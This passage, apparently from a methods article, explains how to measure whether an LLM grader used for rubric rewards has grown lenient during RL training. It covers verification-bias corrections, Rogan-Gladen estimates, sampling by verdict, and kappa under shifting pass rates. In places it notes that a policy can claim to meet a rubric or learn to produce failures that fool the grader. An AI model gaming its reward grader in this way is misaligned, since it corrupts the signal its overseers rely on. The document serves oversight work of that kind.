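In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every response in a group, depending on the dataset and policy. The total reward still varies as long as a few criteria get different verdicts across responses. But in the run by Wang and colleagues where the policy claimed to meet the rubric, all eight responses got full credit in 41.2% of prompt groups after 600 steps. These groups can affect the policy only through a length penalty or another reward term.

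The policy had not simply mastered those prompts. The full-credit groups alone contribute 0.412 to the original average of 0.830. After regrading, the average over all responses was 0.404, and no reward on this dataset can be negative because every criterion has a positive weight. Even if every response outside those groups had dropped to zero, some inside them must have lost credit. In practice many probably did. (The regrading used the same model with stricter instructions, not experts.)

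A validation sample from full-credit groups contains only pass verdicts, so it can show how many of the grader's passes are wrong but not how many of its fails are. Sensitivity on such a sample is always 100%, specificity is 0% if there are any true failures, and kappa is either 0 or undefined. These figures don't measure how the grader performs on other prompts.

Having experts label all eight responses in a full-credit group is more informative. If the experts also give every response full credit, the policy has nothing more to learn from that prompt under that rubric. If they deduct the same amount from every response, the grader's scores are too high, but it has not missed any difference between the responses. If the experts' totals vary, the grader has missed a difference that the policy could have learned from.

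A random sample of 100 groups from that checkpoint would contain about 41 with full credit, so at most 59 could be used to compare the grader's ranking with the experts'. Excluding the full-credit groups would save labels but hide many of the false passes. It is better to deliberately sample both kinds and report them separately, along with how common each is at that checkpoint.

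## Comparing two checkpoints when failures are rare

To find out whether a grader has changed during training, a team has to measure its error rates at both checkpoints. The false-pass rate is hard to measure late in training because it can be estimated only from failures, and few are left. If experts label 500 random judgements at a pass rate of 0.98, they will find about 10 failures. If the grader caught 8 of them, its measured specificity is 0.80, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions in small samples, runs from 0.49 to 0.94. The grader could be missing anywhere from about half of all failures to one in 17. Even if it had caught all 10, the interval would extend down to 0.72.

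| Aim | Failures needed | Random labels at π = 0.50 | Random labels at π = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a specificity of 0.80 to within 10 points | 60 | 120 | 3,000 |
| Measure it to within 5 points | 245 | 490 | 12,250 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 0.80 to 0.60 | 82 per checkpoint | 164 | 4,100 |

Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a similar limit for calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the number of labels times the model's error rate is well below 1, no method can reliably detect a miscalibration as large as the error rate. Simple counting gives a similar limit for grader specificity, which the theorem doesn't cover. At a pass rate of 0.98, a random sample of 50 labeled outputs contains one failure on average, and 36% of such samples contain none. Wang also shows that an auditor who chooses which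 outputs to label needs fewer labels. A team validating a grader might therefore try using the grader's own verdicts to choose which outputs to label.

### Sampling by the grader's verdict

Suppose the lenient grader from earlier sections (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.80) judges 10,000 responses with a true pass rate of 0.98, failing 650 and passing 9,350. Experts label 250 responses from each group, and the resulting counts match their expected values, rounded to whole numbers.

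| | Grader fails | Grader passes |
|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 650 | 9,350 |
| Labelled by experts | 250 | 250 |
| Experts fail | 62 | 1 |
| Experts pass | 188 | 249 |
| Judgements each label stands for | 2.6 | 37.4 |

If the team treats the 500 labels as a random sample, specificity is 62/63, or 0.98, and sensitivity is 249/437, or 0.57. The true specificity is 0.80 and the true sensitivity is 0.95. The sample contains far too many of the grader's fail verdicts, which makes a lenient grader look strict.

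Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when a test result affects who gets the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients screened by imaging. Of the 100 with abnormal images, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of the 400 with normal images, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Among patients with a biopsy, imaging seems to detect 91% of disease, but the figure after correction is 57%.

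Begg and Greenes published the correction in 1983. It applies the proportions found among the labelled cases to all cases with the same test result. For a grader, let F and P be its total numbers of fail and pass verdicts. Let a be the share of labelled fail verdicts that experts also fail, and b the share of labelled pass verdicts that experts fail. Then

specificity = F × a / (F × a + P × b)

sensitivity = P × (1 − b) / [P × (1 − b) + F × (1 − a)]

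In the example, a is 62/250 and b is 1/250. Specificity becomes 161 / (161 + 37), or 0.81, and sensitivity becomes 0.95. Any other statistic computed from the four counts needs the same weights. They raise raw agreement, for example, from 0.62 to 0.95.

Published checks of graders don't always weight every metric. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) sampled ten cases per judge, divided among positive, negative and borderline verdicts. It weighted precision and recall back to the full set of audits but computed kappa on the sampled cases alone, so its kappa reflects the mix of verdicts chosen for the sample rather than the mix in the full set. According to the paper, ten samples can expose a badly miscalibrated judge but can't tightly bound its error rate.

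### One false pass

The weighting removes the bias, but the corrected specificity of 0.81 depends on a single false pass among the 250 labelled pass verdicts, which the weighting counts as 37. The next table shows what the team would report if it found a different number of false passes and the fail verdicts stayed the same. The probabilities are calculated from the 40 false passes actually present among the 9,350 pass verdicts.

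| False passes found | Corrected specificity | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.81 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 20% |
| 3 | 0.59 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.52 | 2% |

Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in their imaging example. Going from two missed cases to one raises the corrected detection rate from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. They also re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test that had found no missed cases and reported a corrected rate of 100%. A single missed case would have reduced that rate to 70%. A heart disease study with 32 missed cases was much more stable, since changing that number to 25 or 40 moved its result of 65% by only about three points. In the grader example, experts would have to label about 7,000 pass verdicts to find 30 false passes.

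Sampling equally by verdict doesn't improve the estimate of specificity here. The Wilson interval for one false pass in 250 pass verdicts gives a specificity between 0.44 and 0.96, slightly wider than the 0.49 to 0.94 from 500 random labels. A random sample of 500 would include about 468 pass verdicts, and so about two false passes instead of one. The equal split does improve the estimates of fail-verdict precision and sensitivity, because it gives the team many more fail verdicts to examine.

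The best split therefore depends on what the team wants to estimate. With 500 labels, a standard variance calculation puts about 450 on pass verdicts to estimate specificity, or about 450 on fail verdicts to estimate sensitivity. An equal split can also increase the error when estimating accuracy. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, by grouping its answers by stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of labels, but 2.46 points when each group got labels in proportion to its size.

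Expert mistakes also matter more under these weights. If an expert wrongly fails one more of the 250 labelled outputs that the grader passed, corrected specificity drops from 0.81 to 0.68, so the fail labels in that group are especially worth checking a second time.

### Looking where a second grader disagrees

Most of the effort goes into reading good responses that the grader passed. A second grader can narrow the search if it catches failures that the first one misses. Suppose the second grader fails 36 of the 40 false passes and 466 of the 9,310 good responses that the first grader passed. The two graders then disagree on 502 of the first grader's passes, which include nearly all the false ones.

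The team could label 100 of the 502 disagreements and 150 of the 8,848 cases that both graders passed. It would expect to find about seven false passes among the 100 disagreements. Each labelled disagreement represents about 5 judgements, and each labelled case that both graders passed represents about 59. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the required extension of the Begg and Greenes method, which applies when several screening tests together determine who gets examined. The calculation is the same as before, but with a separate proportion for each combination of verdicts.

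With 250 labels spread at random over the pass verdicts, the estimated number of false passes has a standard error of 39, almost as large as the true number, 40. Using the second grader reduces the standard error to 20. But if the second grader misses 20 of the 40 false passes because it makes the same mistakes as the first, the standard error is still 36.

Labelling only the disagreements would save effort, but the team would miss every failure that both graders pass. In the case with shared blind spots, it would count 20 false passes instead of 40 and report a specificity of 0.89. Weighting can correct the result only if every pass verdict has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for labelling.

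A random sample of the cases that both graders pass also leaves the number of false passes uncertain. If experts find no failures in 150 of these cases, the true failure rate among them could still be as high as 2% (a one-sided 95% bound). That would mean about 175 more false passes, and specificity could be as low as 0.43. The second grader gives a better estimate if its errors differ from the first grader's, but 150 labels are too few to show that they do.

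### Planted and retained failures

A team can also create failures by having an editor change the dose in 250 good responses from the late checkpoint, then count how many the grader catches. This measures specificity on wrong doses to within about five percentage points and takes far less work than finding 250 natural failures.

A test with planted errors covers only the kinds of failure the editor planted, and an editor who doesn't know which failures fool this grader is unlikely to reproduce them. Collot and colleagues make a related point about validation sets in general: adding extra cases of a rare class introduces an artificial shift. A grader that misses many planted errors clearly has a problem, but one that catches 98% of them may still miss half of the policy's own errors. The test is more relevant if the editor imitates false passes that experts have already found in responses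 from late checkpoints.

Failures saved from an early checkpoint at least come from the policy itself. If the team saved 250 of them with expert labels, it can run the grader on them again late in training. The text and labels are the same, so any change in the results beyond ordinary run-to-run variation must come from the grading system. For example, the provider may have updated the model, or someone may have edited the prompt. Saved failures can't show how the grader handles the mistakes the policy makes now.

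The two measurements help find why specificity changed. Suppose it is 0.80 on the early failures both times but 0.55 on new ones. The grader still treats the early failures as it did before, so the cause lies in the new responses or their labels. Either the remaining failures are harder to recognise, the policy has learned to produce failures that fool the grader, or the experts' mistakes make up a larger share of the fail labels.

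### Estimating the true pass rate

A team usually has thousands of grader verdicts for every expert label, so it may want to estimate the true pass rate from the verdicts. The Rogan–Gladen correction does this:

π = (q − false-pass rate) / J

For the lenient grader, a grader pass rate q of 0.935 gives (0.935 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 0.98. The formula requires a positive J, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states as the assumption that the judge does better than random guessing.

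Late in training, the poorly measured specificity has little effect on the estimate. Using 0.49 instead of 0.80 lowers the estimate only from 0.98 to 0.97. Sensitivity matters more because nearly all responses are good. Using a sensitivity of 0.94 instead of 0.95 raises the estimate to 0.99, and using 0.96 lowers it to 0.97.

Dividing by J also magnifies every error in the inputs. An error of one percentage point in q becomes 1.3 points if J is 0.75 and 10 points if J is 0.10. Lee and colleagues build their confidence interval on this variance, where s is sensitivity, c is specificity, n is the number of grader verdicts, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled passes and failures:

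variance ≈ [ q(1 − q)/n + π² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ ] / J²

Simple versions of these intervals are too narrow when counts are small. Lee and colleagues therefore add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each labelled class, and about two passes and two fails to the unlabelled verdicts, before computing anything. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly. In simulations with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, their 95% intervals contained the true pass rate close to 95% of the time.

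Suppose the team has 10,000 verdicts with a grader pass rate q of 0.935, plus 500 random labels. The grader catches 8 of 10 failures and passes 466 of 490 good responses. The adjusted counts are 9 of 12 and 467 of 492, and the interval for the true pass rate π runs from 0.95 to 1.00. The 500 labels alone give a pass rate of 0.98 with a Wilson interval from 0.96 to 0.99, so the correction makes the estimate less precise.

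An alternative called prediction-powered inference starts from the pass rate among the labelled responses and adjusts it:

π = labelled pass rate + λ × (q on all responses − q on labelled responses)

The basic method sets λ to 1, and a tuned version chooses λ to minimize the variance. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that even the basic method has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. The table gives standard errors for the lenient grader with 500 random labels and unlimited verdicts.

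| Method | π = 0.50 | π = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 2.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | 1.5 | 0.6 |

With unlimited verdicts, the best λ reduces the variance of the labels-only estimate by a fraction of exactly φ², which is 58% at a pass rate of 0.50 and 18% at 0.98. These are the same reductions as for the training signal. The two standard errors given as 0.6 are 0.63 and 0.57 before rounding. For the lenient grader, the Rogan–Gladen estimate beats the labels-only estimate only at pass rates between about 0.33 and 0.87, and a policy can leave that range during training.

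Real judges also often fall outside the useful range. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges against human votes from Chatbot Arena, and for all seven, using the labels for a direct estimate would have been more precise. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers on MMLU-Pro. Correcting for the checker's errors saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairings, even though their calculation left out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to calibrate the checker. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many labels as a direct estimate.

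A team that labels failures to estimate the pass rate, π, can still have too few to measure specificity. According to a formula in Choi and colleagues, the Rogan–Gladen estimate at a pass rate of 0.98 is most precise when only about 18 of 500 calibration labels are for failures. That split is sensible for estimating π, but the interval for specificity would be very wide.

### Reusing early error rates

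One advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that its labels can come from a sample with a different pass rate from the responses being evaluated. Lee and colleagues simulated responses with a true pass rate of 0.50 and varied the pass rate of the labelled set from 0.25 to 0.75. Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased, but the other corrections they tested, including the basic prediction-powered one, did not. A team might therefore label 500 judgements early in training, when failures are common, and use the grader error rates estimated from them for the rest of training.

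This works only if the error rates stay the same, which is what the team is trying to find out. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example in which Mistral Large judged biology answers from two models. Its J was 0.38 on answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers by Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but with one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan–Gladen estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which is too wide to show which model is better but includes the true difference.

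Testing for a difference in J helps but isn't enough. On maths answers, the interval for the difference in Mistral's J between the two models included zero. The models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, but with shared error rates, Gemma appeared to be behind by 3 to 16 points. The paper therefore treats J and its difference as warning signs. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that a team can reuse its error rates, especially if the late checkpoint's interval is wide because the sample has only 10 failures.

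### Resampling by prompt

The Wilson intervals above assume that judgements are independent. In rubric data they usually aren't, because one misreading of a response can affect the verdicts on several criteria, and all the responses to a prompt share its difficulty and its rubric. Late in training, the few remaining failures may also come from a handful of hard prompts.

Suppose 60 failures come from 12 prompts, five from each, and the grader's errors on failures from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. A standard formula divides the sample size by

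1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

The 60 failures carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. If the grader caught 80% of them, the confidence interval for specificity widens from 0.68–0.88 to 0.58–0.92.

The bootstrap can account for this even when the correlation is unknown. It repeatedly resamples the data, recalculates the statistic each time, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that drawing single judgements understates the uncertainty, and recommend drawing whole items with all their criteria. For prompt groups, the natural unit is the prompt, with all its responses and criteria. If both checkpoints answered the same prompts, each draw should use the same prompts for both. If the team sampled by verdict, every label should keep its weight.

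The bootstrap fails when the important cell is nearly empty. In the example with one false pass among 250 labelled pass verdicts, 37% of simple resamples would leave it out and give a specificity of 1.00. If the team had found no false passes, the interval would have zero width, as with one of the chemistry criteria. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive examination. After correction for verification bias, only 77% of their 95% bootstrap intervals for AUC contained the true value. A team with fewer than about five false passes should report the count and a bound based on it, as in the two-grader example, instead of a bootstrap interval.

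### Abstentions

Some graders may answer "cannot assess" instead of passing or failing a response, and how a team counts these answers changes what specificity means. Suppose the late sample contains 200 true failures, of which the grader fails 120, passes 40 and answers "cannot assess" on 40.

| Treatment of abstentions | Specificity | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.75 | Failures on which the grader gives a verdict |
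| Count them as fails | 0.80 | Training in which an abstention earns no credit |
| Count them as passes | 0.60 | Training in which an abstention earns credit |

To monitor the reward, the team should count abstentions in validation the way the training code does. The team still needs the abstention rate at each checkpoint, because under the second rule specificity stays at 0.80 even if the grader starts abstaining on failures it used to catch. Rao and Callison-Burch note that a shift in abstentions is often the first visible sign of an unstable prompt or a change in the responses.

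An estimate that leaves out abstentions applies to all responses only if the grader would have done equally well on the ones it declined, which is unlikely if it declines the hard ones. If responses are sampled by verdict, abstentions should be a separate group with its own weight. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* does this for a breast cancer test that can return a "suspect" result, extending the Begg and Greenes correction to a table with three rows.

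Experts also abstain, which leaves some cases without a reference label. Ten such cases in a sample of 500 would hardly matter at a pass rate of 0.50, but at 0.98 they are as numerous as the known failures. If the grader passed all ten and they were really failures, a specificity of 8/10 would become 8/20. The team should calculate specificity twice, once without these cases and once counting every one the grader passed as a failure.

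### Has the grader changed, or only the pass rate?

Once the team has the grader's error rates on both checkpoints, it can return to comparing them. In this example, the policy has changed, and so have the grader's error rates.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, π | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Sensitivity | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Raw agreement | 0.875 | 0.949 |
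| Cohen's kappa | 0.75 | 0.49 |

Raw agreement rose by seven points, although the false-pass rate more than doubled, from 20% to 45%. Kappa fell by 0.26. The higher pass rate would have lowered kappa even if the grader had not changed, so we need to separate its effect from the grader's.

To answer that, the team can change one thing at a time and compute the combinations that never occurred.

| | π = 0.50 | π = 0.95 |
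|---|---|---|
| Error rates from A | agreement 0.875, kappa 0.75 | agreement 0.943, kappa 0.55 |
| Error rates from B | agreement 0.760, kappa 0.52 | agreement 0.949, kappa 0.49 |

Changing the pass rate first lowers kappa from 0.75 to 0.55, so the pass rate seems responsible for 0.20 of the fall and the error rates for the remaining 0.06. Changing the error rates first lowers kappa from 0.75 to 0.52, so they seem responsible for 0.23 and the pass rate for 0.03. Both calculations are correct, but they divide the fall differently because the effect of an error rate on kappa depends on the pass rate. Nothing in the data makes one order preferable to the other.

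For raw agreement, the two orders give effects of opposite sign for the change in error rates. At a pass rate of 0.95, the new error rates raise agreement by 0.007, because the small gain in sensitivity applies to 19 times as many responses as the large loss in specificity. At a pass rate of 0.50, the same change lowers agreement by 0.115.

Averaging the two orders would attribute 0.11 of the fall in kappa to the pass rate and 0.15 to the error rates. This gives a single answer, but one that comes from the averaging rule rather than from anything the grader did. The team should compare the error rates directly, since they show that the grader now passes 45% of failures instead of 20%.

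The comparison needs confidence intervals. Suppose experts label 500 random judgements from each checkpoint. The grader catches 200 of 250 failures at A and 14 of 25 at B. The measured drop in specificity is 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 43, assuming independent judgements. Specificity has probably fallen, but the team can't tell whether the drop is small or very large. Measured sensitivity rises by about 2 points, from 238 of 250 to 461 of 475, but the interval runs from −1 to +5, which is compatible with no change.

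J falls from 0.75 to 0.52 in this example, so it would also reveal the problem. J would not have fallen if sensitivity had risen as much as specificity fell. For example, a strict grader might pass 75% of good responses and 5% of bad ones before training, then 95% of good responses and 25% of bad ones later. J is 0.70 both times, but the grader has become five times as likely to pass a bad response.

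### What to report

The entries in the following table should appear for each checkpoint, with the raw counts, so that readers can recalculate any statistic they prefer.

| Quantity | Question it answers | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, π | How has the policy changed? | Interval, and whether it comes from labels or corrected grader verdicts |
| Specificity | How many failures does the grader catch? | Interval, number of failures labelled and number of false passes found |
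| Sensitivity | How many good responses does it recognise? | Interval, and results for criteria with heavy weights |
| Fail-verdict precision | How many of its fail verdicts are right? | Pass rate, and number of fail verdicts labelled |
| Phi within prompts | How much of the reward signal reflects quality? | Number of prompts where phi is undefined |
| Kappa or raw agreement | How well do the verdicts match on this sample? | Pass rate, and the value expected from an unchanged grader |
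| Specificity on saved early failures | Does the grading system still treat the same text the same way? | Grader version and prompt, and when the failures were collected |
| Abstention rates | How often do the grader and the experts give no verdict? | How training and validation count abstentions |
| Sampling method | Which judgements do the labels represent? | Selection probabilities, weights and number of prompts |
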